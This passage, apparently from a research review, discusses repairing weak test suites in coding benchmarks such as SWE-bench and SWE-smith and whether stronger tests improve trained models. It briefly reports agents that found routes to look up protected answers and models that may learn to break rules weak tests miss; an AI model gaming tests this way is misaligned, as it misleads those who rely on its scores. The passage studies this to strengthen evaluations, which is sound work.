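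### Repairing a suite

Repairing a test suite requires a test that the reference passes and the wrong program fails. Running the test on both programs shows whether it meets this requirement, and Rajan found that skipping this check is risky. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block known wrong patches on the SWE-bench tasks, and of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference. Some had simple mistakes, such as a wrong import path. One expected a function to decode special characters in web pages when its purpose is to encode them. Adding such a test would make the suite reject every correct program.

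A model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. It predicted in 92 cases that a test would block its target, and execution could settle 61 of them. The judge was wrong in 30 of those 61, with 14 tests failing on the reference and 16 passing on both the reference and the target. In the run with the cleanest comparison, the judge classified seven of eight tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. A fault in Rajan's own software also went unnoticed at first. A rerun overwrote a file, which caused later repair attempts to target the wrong patches.

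Rajan then ran the tests to decide which to keep, and applied this method to 324 fixes from the SWE-smith records that models had judged wrong. For 290 of them (90%), the pipeline produced a test that the reference solution passed and the fix failed. Some of these tests may reject acceptable patches, because the models could have misjudged the fixes.

Blocking one known program may leave the gap partly open, as D shows for the fifth test of `top_scores`. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) found that closing one route agents had used to look up protected answers left another open. They therefore let agents attempt the repaired task again, and they check that honest solutions still pass. A good repair can also catch programs that nobody had examined. Rajan's new tests for eight DeepSWE tasks rejected 31 of 437 passing patches, including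 19 that no reviewer had seen, though some of those 19 could be correct programs that the tests wrongly reject.

That risk remains because the reference may be wrong, and even if it is right, other correct programs may behave differently. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong. In 15 of the SWE-smith cases that reviewers called harmless, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. A test of `top_scores` might request ten records from a list of three and expect all three back because A returns them. The specification doesn't cover that case, so the test would unfairly reject a program that raised an error. Running each new test on several correct programs by different authors would expose some of these mistakes.

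### Do stronger tests produce better models?

Repairing the tests makes the reward a better measure of the programs, but it may not improve the model. Zhao and colleagues gave agents visible tests that combined features, without training any model. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. They suggest that better tests help an agent that could already do the work, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

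The results are more consistent for training, where the quality of the tests affected what the model learned. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against different tests and measured it on 945 new competition problems with the benchmark's own suites. The model solved 15.9% after training on the original tests, 15.3% after training on UTRL's, and less than 12% after training on tests written by GPT-4o.

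Ye and colleagues used four 7-billion-parameter models to compare the original tests for a set of competition problems with tests they generated. The new tests raised the average score on three benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.8 points. One printed average implies a gain of 4.0, but the underlying scores give a gain of 1.2. Ye and colleagues published one result per condition, so some of these gains could be variation between runs.

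They also trained a model on 10,000 tasks from KodCode, a dataset with weak tests. The reward soon approached 1, so most groups had equal rewards and the model learned little. Its average score fell slightly, from 57.2 to 56.7. The score was 57.7 when they removed tasks that were easy or had few tests, and 58.8 when they also replaced the tests. The new tests account for only the last 1.1 points. Easy tasks would have pushed the reward towards 1 even with perfect tests.

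*Arctic-SWE* reports that strengthening the tests improved agents' results on new tasks but lowered their scores on the training tasks, as expected when a suite stops accepting some wrong programs. The headline result, in which a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, also reflects better tasks and a better training system, so the gain on new tasks from stronger tests alone is smaller.

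*Arctic-SWE* reports its main results on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, whose test suites also have gaps. If training on the original tests had led a model to break rules that these benchmarks don't test either, its scores would not reflect that, and the comparison would understate the benefit of the stronger tests.
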